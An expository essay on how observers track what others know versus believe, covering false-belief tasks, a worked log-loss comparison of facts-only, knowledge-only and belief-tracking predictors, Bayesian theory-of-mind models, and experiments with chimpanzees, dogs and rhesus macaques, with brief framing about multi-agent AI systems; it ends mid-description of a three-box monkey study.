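# Why it matters whether AI systems track what others know or what they believe

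## What it means to track what another agent knows or believes

Theory of mind, or mindreading, is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to use those states to predict or explain what they do. The primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff (1978) introduced the term when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. The states they listed included purpose, knowledge, belief, doubting, guessing and pretending. Knowledge and belief matter most for predicting where someone will look for an object or judging whether she needs to be told something. An observer who can track what others know may still be unable to track what they believe, though knowledge and belief are easy to confuse because, on most accounts, a person who knows where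 her keys are also believes that they are there.

The difference matters in practice for artificial systems. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece, and many current models write a reasoning trace, a text for their own use, before they answer. Because such models can converse, write software and operate other programs, people now use them as assistants and also have several work on one job, where each has to allow for what the others have and have not seen. Bio and Khemlani (2026) make the general point in *Naïve epistemics* that communication depends on reasoning about what others know and believe.

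### One scene, four states

Suppose a partner watches someone put a key into box A, which is next to box B, then leaves the room and later comes back to fetch the key. An observer who stayed in the room the whole time has to work out what the partner knows or believes about where the key is.

If nobody has touched the key, the partner knows it is in box A. An observer who represents her as knowing this makes a knowledge attribution, which requires the observer to also take it to be true that the key is there.

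In another version of the scene, a screen blocks the partner's view while the key goes in. She is ignorant, which here means that she lacks information, not that she holds a wrong view. She may be aware that she doesn't know which box to open.

In a variation on the original scenario, someone moves the key to box B while the partner is out. She now has a false belief, one that does not match the facts, because the key was moved without her knowledge. An observer who represents her as believing the key is in box A makes a belief attribution. This does not commit the observer to any view about where the key really is.

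In the final case, someone takes the key out of box A while the partner is away and then puts it back. Her belief that the key is in box A is true, but it isn't knowledge, because she is right only by luck. She would believe the same thing if the other person had put the key in box B instead.

| What happens | Where the key is | Where the partner takes it to be | Her state |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the key go into A, and nobody touches it | A | A | Knowledge |
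| A screen hides the boxes from her while the key goes into A | A | No view | Ignorance |
| She sees the key go into A, and someone moves it to B in her absence | B | A | False belief |
| She sees the key go into A, and someone removes it and puts it back in her absence | A | A | True belief without knowledge |

The case in which someone removes the key and puts it back is hard to classify, and researchers do not label it consistently. *Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2021) discusses an experiment in which food leaves a container and returns to it while a competitor is absent. The paper calls the competitor ignorant in one passage, but says in another that an agent in this position has a true belief without knowledge. Both descriptions have some merit, since the agent does not know where the food is, but the second is more exact because the agent still has a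 belief about its location and could act on it.

The scene also assumes that the partner wants the key. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978) argued that an animal's actions show what it thinks only given some assumption about what it wants, and vice versa. An observer trying to predict the partner's next move likewise has to consider both what the partner thinks and what it wants.

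### What sets knowledge apart

In *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution* (2017), Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, explains that a factive state, such as knowing, can link an agent only to the truth, whereas a non-factive state, such as believing, can link an agent to truths or falsehoods. She argues that researchers have often distinguished accurate from inaccurate states of mind when the distinction that matters is between factive and non-factive ones. In the example of the key that someone removed and put back, the partner's state of mind is accurate but non-factive, because a state of that kind could just as well have been wrong.

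Phillips and his co-authors, a group of psychologists and philosophers, start from what people ordinarily mean when they say someone knows something, and identify four features of knowledge in that sense.

The first is factivity, which means that an observer can credit others with knowing only what the observer takes to be true. An observer who thinks that astronauts landed on the moon can say that Bob believes the landing was faked, but not that he knows it. If the observer in the key scene had dozed off and missed the move to box B, the observer would think the partner knew where the key was, and would be wrong about both the partner and the key.

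Knowledge is also more than true belief. Phillips and colleagues give the example of John, who puts a house key in his jacket pocket and thinks it is still there, though it fell out immediately. A second house key, which he has forgotten, happens to be in the jacket's other pocket. His belief that he has a house key in his pocket is therefore true, yet it seems wrong to say that he knows it. Philosophers have discussed such cases at length since Edmund Gettier published a short paper on them in 1963.

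Third, others can know things that the observer does not. Someone can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without having any idea where to buy one. The observer's lack of information that another agent has is called egocentric ignorance. It is compatible with factivity, because the observer can represent the other agent as having the true answer without knowing what that answer is. For example, an observer who stood behind the screen while the partner watched the key go in can represent her as knowing *where* the key is, even though the observer doesn't know the location.

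The last mark of knowledge is that it does not depend on one particular sense. The partner could learn that the key is in box A by hearing it drop in or feeling it there with her hand. She could also open box B, find it empty, and infer where the key is without ever perceiving it. An observer who registers only what the partner has *seen* is therefore tracking something narrower than knowledge.

Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, doubts that this list distinguishes knowledge from true belief. Other people can also have true beliefs that the observer lacks, and belief is no more tied to a single sense than knowledge is. Being true does not separate knowledge from true belief either. The only feature left is that knowledge is "more than true belief", which describes only what knowledge isn't. She proposes instead a stricter reading of factivity, in which knowledge is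 a type of mental state that *necessarily* binds an agent only to truths. She illustrates it with a cage that holds a hidden zebra and a donkey painted to look like one. A visitor who sees only the donkey correctly reports a zebra in the cage, but the visitor's mental state is not of a type that has to reflect the truth.

This reading also suggests why attributing knowledge is useful. An observer who recognises that the partner knows where the key is can learn its location by watching her, without investigating separately, whereas an observer who recognises only that she has a belief about its location must still check whether the belief is true. Phillips and colleagues similarly conclude that people attribute knowledge largely to learn from others.

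Nagel also warns of a problem relevant to nearly every experiment in the field. An agent who knows that something is in a drawer and an agent who merely has a true belief that it is there will both reach for the drawer. A subject who correctly predicts the reach therefore has not shown which state she attributed to the agent, if she attributed one at all. Some published studies add to the confusion by using "true belief" to label a condition in which the agent saw everything and plainly knew.

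### Why false belief became the test

Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach some bananas. The bananas hung overhead, lay outside the bars, lay outside with a box in the way, or lay outside with a box full of cement blocks in the way. The trainer froze the tape on its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them.

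Premack and Woodruff recognized that there were rival explanations for the choices made by Sarah, the chimpanzee they tested. She might have been completing a sequence familiar from her own life, or picking what she would have done in the actor's place. To test the second explanation, they had her choose outcomes for a trainer she liked and a man she disliked. She chose good outcomes for the trainer and mostly mishaps for the man, so her choices depended on who the actor was. They still did not show what she thought the actor knew, as opposed to what she herself knew about boxes and bananas.

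Three philosophers who commented on the paper, Daniel Dennett, Gilbert Harman and Bennett, focused on this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) sets out their reasoning. When two animals both know where the food is, one can predict the other from its own knowledge of the location, without thinking about the other's mind. The evidence that makes a belief true, such as the sight of food going into a container, can also serve as a simple learned cue. A convincing test therefore needs the two animals to differ in what they take to be true. That difference is hard to get with perception and knowledge because they are factive, meaning that one can only perceive or know what is true, but a false belief provides it.

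Dennett proposed a version with a locker of bananas and its key. A chimpanzee watches an experimenter leave the key in box A. While the experimenter is away, a second person moves it to box B, in full view of the chimpanzee. If the chimpanzee attributes beliefs, it should expect the experimenter to go to box A, even though it knows the key is in box B. Bennett suggested much the same test, in which the chimpanzee Sarah sees the key turned while the man is not looking. He wanted her to reveal her prediction by acting for her own ends, in a situation where her best move depended on the man's, rather than by sorting photographs.

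The idea became a standard procedure in research with children. In *Beliefs about Beliefs*, Wimmer and Perner (1983) told children aged three to nine two short stories in which a character puts an object in one place and someone moves it while he is away. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells the best-known one. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the children where he will look for it.

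A child who says "the cupboard" has predicted Maxi's action from where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. Many younger children say "the drawer" because they predict his action from where the chocolate actually is, not because they are simply guessing. Researchers usually also ask where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it, and they often exclude children who get these control questions wrong, so that they don't mistake a memory lapse for a failure to understand belief.

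The original stories had a less often mentioned second part, in which Maxi wants either to tell a friend where the chocolate is or to mislead a rival. Since he is wrong about where it is, his honest directions will send the friend to the empty cupboard, and his lie may well send the rival to the right drawer. Children who had answered the first question correctly also got this part right 85% of the time.

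In the Sally–Anne task, a later and simpler version that psychologists devised for children with autism, Sally takes the part of Maxi. In the unexpected-contents task, also a later version, a child finds sweets in a crayon box and then has to say what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in it. All of these tasks require more than an understanding of belief. According to Bloom and German (2000), a child doing the Sally–Anne task must follow two characters through a story, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now. A child may answer wrongly because of trouble with any of these steps.

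False-belief tasks can also miss an observer's ability to track who knows what, because an observer could be good at this and still fail every such task. *Factive theory of mind* argues that a good test requires the observer to track another agent's understanding of the world and keep it separate from the observer's own, but doesn't require a false belief. Egocentric ignorance meets both conditions without anyone being wrong, so the paper proposes a "diverse-knowledge task". Such tests are still in the minority. When Phillips searched Google Scholar in January 2018 for work on theory of mind, terms for belief tests returned 7,930 results and terms for knowledge or ignorance tests returned 897.

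### Two views of how the attributions relate

An old and still common view in philosophy treats belief as the basic notion and knowledge as belief plus truth, justification, and whatever else is needed to exclude luck. Applied to psychology, this view implies that an observer deciding whether the partner knows where the key is first represents where she believes it to be, then compares that with the facts, then asks whether she came by the belief in the right way. If so, people should attribute beliefs faster than they attribute knowledge, and children should start attributing beliefs earlier.

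Alternatively, observers may attribute knowledge directly, by a separate and simpler process that doesn't involve calculating beliefs. The partner watched the key go in and nothing has changed since, so the observer links her to the fact. This account is appealing partly because the process demands less of the observer. Someone can believe anything, that the key is in box A or in Timbuktu, so an observer of beliefs must be ready to represent arbitrary contents and keep them separate from its own picture of reality. Psychologists call this separation decoupling. *Mindreading in Conversation* says the field has come to treat decoupling as the signature of full human mindreading, and notes a large body of evidence that attributing states such as belief is slow and taxing. An observer attributing knowledge can rely on the picture of the world it already has.

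None of this turns on whether knowing something entails believing it. Nagel accepts the standard view that it does, and still holds that observers pick out knowledge first. (A child can recognise a square without first classing it as a rectangle and then measuring the sides.)

Phillips and colleagues argue that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief, in the sense that it came first in evolution, comes first in childhood or takes less time. They leave open whether attributing belief depends on attributing knowledge, so the two abilities might be independent. Nagel goes further and treats belief as a loosened form of knowledge, which observers detect largely by adapting the patterns they use to detect knowledge. In the Maxi story, for example, the false belief is that the chocolate is where he recently knew it to be. In *What Does Knowledge Explain?* (2013), Stephen Butterfill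 had already objected to an earlier statement of this position. He allows that knowledge may be a mental state in its own right, but denies that recognising belief requires a concept of knowledge, and he complains that Nagel used the developmental evidence selectively.

The positions differ over which observers could exist. If knowledge attribution is belief attribution with extra checks, any observer that can attribute knowledge can also attribute belief. If knowledge attribution doesn't depend on belief attribution, some observers could attribute knowledge but not belief, and monkeys appear to be an example. Nagel's stronger claim also rules out observers that can attribute belief but not knowledge, and she reports that no known observer seems to fit that description.

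## How a predicted action depends on the mental state attributed

To forecast where a partner will look, an observer has to get from what she could perceive to what she will do. One procedure for this has four steps. The observer notes what the partner was in a position to see, hear or feel, attributes some state to her on that basis, combines the state with what she wants, and ends up with a probability for each thing she might do. In symbols:

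P(a | e, g) = Σₛ P(s | e) × P(a | s, g)

Here e is the evidence about what the partner perceived, g is her goal, s is a mental state the observer might attribute to her, and a is an action. The sum over s matters when the observer isn't sure of her state, for instance because she may have glanced back through the door as she left.

The predicted action depends on the partner's goal as well as the mental state attributed to them. In the comparison below, the partner always wants the key, so only the attributed state varies.

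### Three predictors and one moved key

The following numbers are invented for illustration. In this version of the key scene, there is a third box, C. The partner sees the key go into A and leaves. While she is away, someone moves the key to B, and when she comes back, she opens A.

A facts-only predictor uses the key's actual location to predict where the partner will go. Allowing for a few slips, it gives B a probability of 0.9 and A and C 0.05 each. A knowledge-only predictor records whether an agent knows a fact, but not what an agent mistakenly believes. It records that the partner doesn't know where the key is now and has no other information to use, so it gives each box 1/3. A belief-tracking predictor records what she believes separately from the facts, and gives A 0.9 and B and C 0.05 each.

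Log loss, a standard way to score such forecasts, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened, measured in nats. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. When the partner opens A, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00 nats, for the facts-only predictor, 1.10 for the knowledge-only predictor and 0.11 for the belief-tracking predictor.

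With only two boxes, an observer could predict that the partner will choose A without representing the partner's view at all, by reasoning that someone who doesn't know will get it wrong. The third box prevents this because that reasoning doesn't determine whether the partner will choose A or C.

How the predictors rank depends on the partner's mental state. The table gives each predictor's loss in the four scenes from the previous section, assuming that a partner who holds a view always acts on it and an ignorant partner picks a box at random.

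| Partner's state | Facts only | Knowledge only | Belief tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ignorance (average loss) | 2.03 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| False belief | 3.00 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| True belief without knowledge | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.11 |

Belief tracking therefore beats knowledge tracking only when the partner has a view that falls short of knowledge. If she never saw where the key went, there is no view to record, and the two do equally well. When someone takes the key out and puts it back, the knowledge-only predictor even does worse than the one that ignores her mind altogether. (An even spread over the boxes is also a generous reading of what such a predictor produces, since monkeys in this position seem to form no expectation at all.)

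If the partner has a false belief in a share q of encounters and knows the location in the rest, the average loss is 0.11 + 2.89q for the facts-only predictor, 0.11 + 0.99q for the knowledge-only predictor, and a constant 0.11 for the belief tracker.

| Share of encounters in which the partner is out of date | Facts only | Knowledge only | Belief tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
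| 10% | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1.55 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.10 | 0.11 |

When partners nearly always witness the same events, predictions based on facts, knowledge or belief are hard to tell apart. As the share of events that only some partners witness grows, moving from facts to knowledge removes about two thirds of the avoidable loss, and moving from knowledge to belief removes the rest.

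The belief tracker can do worse than the knowledge-only predictor when the observer misjudges what the partner saw. If the observer thinks the partner missed the move, but she saw it through a window and opens B, the belief tracker loses 3.00 nats and the knowledge-only predictor still loses 1.10. With these numbers, belief tracking does better on average if the observer makes this mistake in fewer than about 34% of the cases where it thinks she missed the move. An observer can do better still by assigning some probability to each possibility.

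The last step of the procedure can be the same whether a partner knows something or merely believes it. Dilip Ninan's *Knowing, Believing, and Acting as if You Know* points out that Maxi, who falsely believes he knows where his chocolate is, goes to the same place he would go if he knew it was there. Ninan, a philosopher, suggests that representing someone as believing something may partly be representing them as disposed to act as if they knew it. On this proposal, a belief tracker can use the same theory of action it uses for knowers, applied to a world that differs from the real one. The added difficulty is keeping track of that other world.

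### What the extra state costs

For a single fact, such as the key's location, a predictor that tracks only knowledge has to distinguish two states, since the partner either has the information or lacks it. A predictor that tracks beliefs has to distinguish v + 1 states, because she might believe any of the fact's v possible values or have no belief about it. For n separate facts, the totals are 2ⁿ and (v + 1)ⁿ. With five facts that can each take four values, there are 32 knowledge states and 3,125 belief states. With ten such facts, there are 1,024 knowledge states and almost ten million belief states.

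An observer tracking what an agent knows only has to record whether the agent knows each fact, because the observer's own picture of the world already contains the facts. *Actual Knowledge*, the reply by Phillips and colleagues to commentaries on their article, suggests that an observer who attributes knowledge may therefore avoid reasoning over the "potentially huge number of wrong beliefs" an agent may have.

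Attributing knowledge also saves effort as events unfold. If the observer and the partner both watch someone carry the key from A to B and then to C, the observer updates its own picture twice and doesn't need to track the partner's state separately. Evan Westra argues in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?* that this is why attributing knowledge takes less effort. It would also explain why people and other primates find true belief without knowledge hard to reason about, even though its content agrees with their own. Such a belief could stop matching the observer's at any moment, so the observer has to keep a separate record of it, just as for a false belief. Westra therefore predicts that attributing knowledge should be about as slow as attributing belief when the observer can't simply read the partner's knowledge off its own picture. For example, Lois Lane knows that Superman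 flies but not that Clark Kent does, although they are the same man, and an observer may have to keep track of that distinction.

The number of possible states exaggerates the burden on an observer that only records the partner's mental state. Recording her view of five facts takes five entries whether the observer tracks knowledge or beliefs, with a total of 5 bits for knowledge and about 12 for beliefs. The number of possible states matters when the observer didn't see what the partner saw and has to infer her mental state from her behaviour, because it then has to weigh the possible states against one another.

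Whether belief tracking is worthwhile depends first on how often partners are out of date. If it adds a penalty of c per encounter, in the same units as the loss, it beats knowledge tracking in the illustration when 0.99q is greater than c. With a penalty of 0.1, the partner has to hold a false belief in more than about one encounter in ten. But a nat has no fixed practical value, and a more precise prediction is useful only if the observer would act on it. A rival who wants to reach the key first benefits from knowing that the partner will go to A, because that leaves time to open B. Someone who only wants to know whether the partner needs an update often needs to know only that she missed the move.

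Phillips and colleagues suspect that cases where tracking belief is essential are peripheral to learning from others, especially over the course of primate evolution. Their example is the emperor with no clothes, where getting along with the crowd requires tracking what people think about the clothes. This is a conjecture about how often q was large in the past. Agents that work in separate rooms, or on separate copies of the same files, could miss one another's changes much more often.

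### Learning about the world from a reach

So far the observer has known where the key is. Suppose that it doesn't, and sees the partner reach for A. With three boxes and no other evidence, the probability that the key is in A starts at 1/3. If the observer takes the partner to know where the key is, and expects someone who knows to open the right box nine times in ten, Bayes' rule gives

(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.05) = 0.9

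If the observer thinks she is guessing, she was equally likely to reach for A wherever the key was, so the probability stays at 1/3. Whether the same reach is strong evidence or no evidence depends only on the mental state the observer attributes to her.

This also shows how egocentric ignorance helps an observer learn from others. Before the partner moves, knowing that she knows where the key is doesn't help an observer who lacks that information predict which box she will open, since all three remain equally likely. Once she has moved, the observer can infer from her choice where the key is. This is part of why Phillips and colleagues tie the capacity to learning. A capacity that evolved mainly for prediction would have little need to represent others as knowing more than the observer does.

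In practice, an observer may not know who is informed. Handley-Miner and Young (2021), in *Do knowledge representations facilitate learning under epistemic uncertainty?*, object that the studies behind the learning account leave little room for this doubt, though people face it every day. The calculation can include it. If k is the probability that the partner knows, the reach raises the probability of A to 0.9k + (1 − k)/3, which is about 0.62 when k is one half. The observer therefore learns gradually less from others as doubt about them grows, but still needs some way to estimate k. *Actual Knowledge* concedes the point and looks to research on how people decide whose testimony to trust.

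An observer who tracks beliefs can learn from a mistaken partner too. Suppose the observer never saw where the key was, but knows that someone moved it to a different box after the partner last looked. If the partner reaches for A, that suggests the key was in A when she looked, so the probability that it is there now falls from 1/3 to 0.05, and the probabilities for B and C rise to 0.475 each. An observer who tracks only knowledge would recognize that she is out of date and learn nothing from the reach.

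### Bayesian theory of mind

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that combines predicting actions from mental states with inferring mental states from actions, and compares its inferences with those people make when they watch an agent move. The model extends the framework in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) for inferring beliefs and desires together.

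In their leading example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot. He sees the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this judge that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot, although no Mexican truck ever appears.

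The model takes as input a map, the agent's path, whatever the observer can see of the world, and a prior, meaning the probabilities the observer assigns before the agent moves. For a single action its formula is

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

The left side is the probability the observer wants to find, that of the agent's beliefs B, desires D and percepts P, and of the situation S, given the action A. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer scales the results to add up to one. On the right, Pr(P | S) describes perception, on the assumption that the agent sees everything in its line of sight. Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) describes how the agent's initial belief B₀ changes to B₁ in response to what it sees. Pr(A | B₁, D) describes planning. The agent usually picks the action with the highest expected value, and each step it has to take lowers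 that value slightly. The last term is the prior over initial beliefs, desires and situations.

In the lunch example, a student who liked Korean food best would have no reason to walk around the building, so the planning term makes that explanation unlikely. A student who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the far truck. The remaining explanation is that the student preferred Mexican food and believed a Mexican truck might well be on the other side.

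In the first experiment, 16 participants rated an agent's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenes. In the second, 176 participants saw only an agent's path and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A or B might be closed. In one scene, the agent could see the north spot from the start, went to look at the west spot, then returned north. Most participants concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. This was also the model's answer, and it makes sense if the agent had found A closed.

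Baker and colleagues also tested three simpler models. In TrueBelief, the agent knows the true state of the world. In NoCost, walking is free. MotionHeuristic leaves out mental states and maps cues such as movement towards a truck directly onto ratings. The table shows how closely each model's output correlated with the participants' average ratings on scenes the researchers had not used to fit the model.

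| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Hidden cart positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief is close to the facts-only predictor, so its failure on beliefs is unsurprising. It also does worse than the full model on desires, because an observer who can't represent the student's mistake has no good explanation for his detour. But once the researchers controlled for the broad type of scene, the full model explained essentially none of the remaining variation in desire ratings.

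These results support belief tracking as an account of how adults *interpret* action in small spatial scenes. The agents were animated figures without minds, so the model's fit doesn't measure how well anyone would predict a real partner's actions. The researchers also didn't include a knowledge-only model, in which the agent could be uninformed without holding a false belief. *Actual Knowledge* notes that existing computational models of theory of mind work with beliefs, and calls for simpler ones built on knowledge. Unlike agents in nested models, the agent in this model doesn't think about the observer.

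### Could a rule about behaviour do as well?

An observer could give box A a probability of 0.9 without attributing any belief, by following the rule that agents search where they last saw what they want. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* describes such a behavioural-rule account, which some researchers use to explain how infants appear to pass false-belief tests. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* discusses "smart behaviour reading" as a rival explanation of how chimpanzees compete over hidden food. In the moved-key scene, the rule and the belief tracker make the same forecast and therefore have the same loss, so repeating the scene would not show which one an observer is using.

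The rule is not obviously less demanding, either, because the observer still has to remember where the partner last saw each object, which takes the same v + 1 possibilities as a belief. The observer needs less general machinery, but the rule about seeing doesn't cover cases where the partner hears the key drop into a box, gets a message about it, or works out where it must be. Her goal might also change. If there are four ways of learning a location and five things to do with the information, an observer who links each source directly to each action needs 20 rules, while one who puts a single state in between needs nine links, four into the state and five out of it. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) call such a state an intervening variable and treat it as what separates a mind reader from a behaviour reader.

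MotionHeuristic did about as well as the full model on initial beliefs, which supports the rule account. But it needed ten weights fitted to the first experiment and a separate set of 48 for the second, where it still did clearly worse than the full model. A better set of cues might close the gap, so the comparison counts only against this family of rules.

A more direct test puts the rule and the attribution in conflict. In *Breaking the rules*, researchers taught 18-month-olds that an object that disappeared in one place could turn up in another, then gave them a false-belief task. The infants still looked longer when an experimenter searched the box that held the toy than when she searched the empty one, as if they had expected her to search the empty one. If they had applied the new rule to her search, they should have looked longer when she searched the empty box. However, the training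 was about where objects turn up, and an infant could learn that while keeping an older rule about where people search.

Cecilia Heyes proposed a design that removes the visible cues. The subject tries on two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that differ on the outside only in colour. The subject then watches someone else wear one of the pairs. The wearer's posture and movements are the same either way, so the subject can tell whether she sees anything only by applying its own experience of the goggles. Meltzoff and Brooks ran a similar test with blindfolds. Eighteen-month-olds who had worn a trick see-through blindfold followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more than infants who had worn an ordinary one.

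Lonardo and colleagues adapted the test for 92 pet dogs, using two coloured tunnels, one with a transparent screen inside and the other with an opaque one. The dogs learned which was which. In a check with 32 of them, 23 went first to the transparent tunnel when they wanted to see what an experimenter was doing on the other side. Yet the dogs were no more likely to follow her gaze through the transparent screen than through the opaque one, and in a competitive version they did not prefer to steal food from the spot she couldn't see. Earlier studies had found that dogs respond to whether a person's eyes are open and which way she is facing. A dog that relied on such visible cues would do well in those studies and fail this one, as these dogs did. But a dog could also know what the experimenter sees and not use that knowledge when choosing where to go.

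## What apes and monkeys track in others

Chimpanzees have done better than dogs at working out whether others can see through a screen, at least when competing for food. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) recount in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action* that chimpanzees that had seen through one of two similar-looking screens later preferred to steal a competitor's food from behind the other, opaque one. Chimpanzees failed related tests in which they had to beg from a person wearing a see-through or an opaque mask, or follow that person's gaze. Most primates compete for food rather than cooperate to get it. According to *Japanese Macaques’ (Macaca fuscata) sensitivity to human gaze and visual perspective*, this is one reason critics distrust tests that require an animal to cooperate with a human. Many of the influential studies therefore use competition.

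### Rivals for hidden food

In an experiment that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other from separate rooms and competed for two pieces of food. Both could see one piece, but only the subordinate could see the other. The subordinate strongly preferred the piece that its rival couldn't see. According to *Vicarious representation*, critics disputed this result, but researchers have since replicated it with better controls.

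Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) went on to study whether subordinates respond to what a rival had seen earlier, rather than what it could see at the moment of choosing. Subordinates were more likely to go for food if the dominant had not watched someone hide it, which suggests that they kept track of what the dominant knew. But as Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019) point out in *Do non-human primates really represent others’ ignorance*, the subordinates did not distinguish a dominant that had seen nothing from one that had watched the food being hidden but had not seen it moved afterwards. An observer that tracks beliefs would have reason to treat the two differently, because only the second would have a false belief about where the food was.

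Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) tested chimpanzees in a game where the subject's best choice depended on what its competitor knew. Both animals watched an experimenter hide good food in one of three buckets. While the competitor couldn't see, the experimenter either moved the food to another bucket or lifted it and put it back. The competitor then chose a bucket out of the subject's sight. Finally, the subject could either try a bucket, hoping the good food was still there, or take a worse piece of food that it was certain to get. If the competitor knew where the good food was, it would already have taken it, so the subject should take the worse piece.

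Subjects gambled on the good food more often after the experimenter moved it than in two control conditions, which makes sense because the competitor was now wrong about where it was. But they also gambled more often when the experimenter had only lifted the food and put it back, even though the competitor was still right about its location and would probably have taken it. The subjects acted as if any unseen handling of the food meant that the competitor no longer knew where it was.

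In two other studies, apes did worse than chance when an object was moved without the other agent seeing, which might mean they expected the agent to act on where the object really was. Horschler and colleagues suggest the apes instead followed a social cue. In Krachun and colleagues (2009), a competitor strained to reach a container, and the apes may have chosen that container because of the straining. In Call and Tomasello (1999), a helper with a false belief placed a marker, and the apes may simply have gone to the marker. Krachun and colleagues also measured where the apes looked, with mixed results.

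### Awareness relations

Rhesus macaques show a similar pattern. Marticorena and colleagues (2011) tested them with a violation-of-expectation method, which relies on animals looking longer at events that surprise them. When a person knew where some food was, the monkeys expected the person to reach for the right place. When the food had moved without the person seeing, the monkeys seemed to have no expectation about where the person would reach.

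Researchers usually described such results by saying that primates represent knowledge and ignorance but not belief. Martin and Santos (2016) objected that the evidence covered only knowledge, because no study had shown primates predicting what an ignorant agent would do. They proposed that a primate forms an awareness relation, a link between another agent and a fact that the primate itself takes to be true. If the fact changes without the agent's awareness, the link disappears and nothing replaces it, so the primate doesn't represent the agent as ignorant or as holding an outdated view. An awareness relation is also simpler than ordinary knowledge, because a primate can't use it to represent another agent as knowing something the primate itself doesn't know.

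Horschler and colleagues tested this proposal on free-ranging rhesus macaques at Cayo Santiago, a field station off Puerto Rico. An experimenter knelt behind a small stage and watched a plastic lemon slide into one of two boxes. He raised a screen that blocked his own view but not the monkey's. For some monkeys, the lemon came out of the box and went straight back in. For others, the box opened and closed, showing the lemon for about as long without moving it. The experimenter lowered the screen, reached into either the correct box or the wrong one, and held still for ten seconds while a camera recorded how long the monkey looked. Each monkey saw only one of the four combinations.

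The first experiment used 144 monkeys. The researchers excluded another 165, mostly because they left or missed an important part of the scene, but the camera operator decided when to stop a trial without knowing which version the monkey was seeing. The second experiment, with 199 monkeys, used an apple instead of a lemon and reversed the directions of motion, in case the lemon's movement towards the middle of the stage had drawn the monkeys' attention to the experimenter behind it.

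| Experiment | What moved while the experimenter couldn't see | Average look after a correct reach | Average look after a wrong reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fruit | 3.64 s | 3.54 s |
| First | Box | 2.32 s | 3.19 s |
| Second | Fruit | 3.62 s | 3.63 s |
| Second | Box | 2.36 s | 3.65 s |

When only the box moved, the monkeys looked longer at a wrong reach, so they still expected the experimenter to go to the fruit. When the fruit had moved and come back, they looked about equally long whichever box he reached into. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant in the first experiment (p = .32 for the interaction) and only just significant in the larger second one (p = .04). The table also shows that the monkeys looked for a long time at *both* reaches after the fruit had moved. A moving fruit might simply hold a monkey's attention for longer, although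 the monkeys also saw movement and the fruit in the box condition.

Horschler and colleagues count the result against the view that monkeys represent knowledge and ignorance, because they think the experimenter knew where the fruit was in both conditions. Whether he did depends on what counts as knowing. After the fruit has left its box and returned, he is right about where it is only by luck, like the partner whose key someone removed and put back. An observer that attributes knowledge in the strict sense should therefore also stop treating him as a knower when the fruit moves, but not when only the box does. So the experiments don't show whether monkeys represent knowledge or use a simpler on/off link. They do count against the views that monkeys track beliefs or that they predict action from the facts alone, since either would lead them to expect a correct reach in every condition.

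A follow-up, *How do non-human primates represent others' awareness of where objects are hidden?* (Horschler, Santos and MacLean, 2021), examined which unseen changes disrupt the monkeys' expectations. Geometric changes to the scene disrupted them more than other changes did. This fits somewhat better with the idea that monkeys track a link between the agent and the object, which spatial changes break, than with the idea that they judge whether the agent is right by luck.

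### Several predictions or none

A monkey that looks equally long when an experimenter reaches into either of two boxes may have no idea what he will do, or it may think he is as likely to reach where he last saw the fruit as where the fruit is now. In *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, a 2024 conference paper, Royka, Horschler and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by adding a third box that never held the fruit. A monkey that expects one of the first two reaches should look longer when the experimenter reaches into the third box, whereas a monkey with no prediction should not.

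All three experiments took place at Cayo Santiago. The stage held three boxes in a row, with a wall between the second and third, and an apple that could slide only between the first two. Each monkey saw the apple on the stage in one familiarization trial and saw the experimenter reach into one of the boxes in another. It then had a single test.

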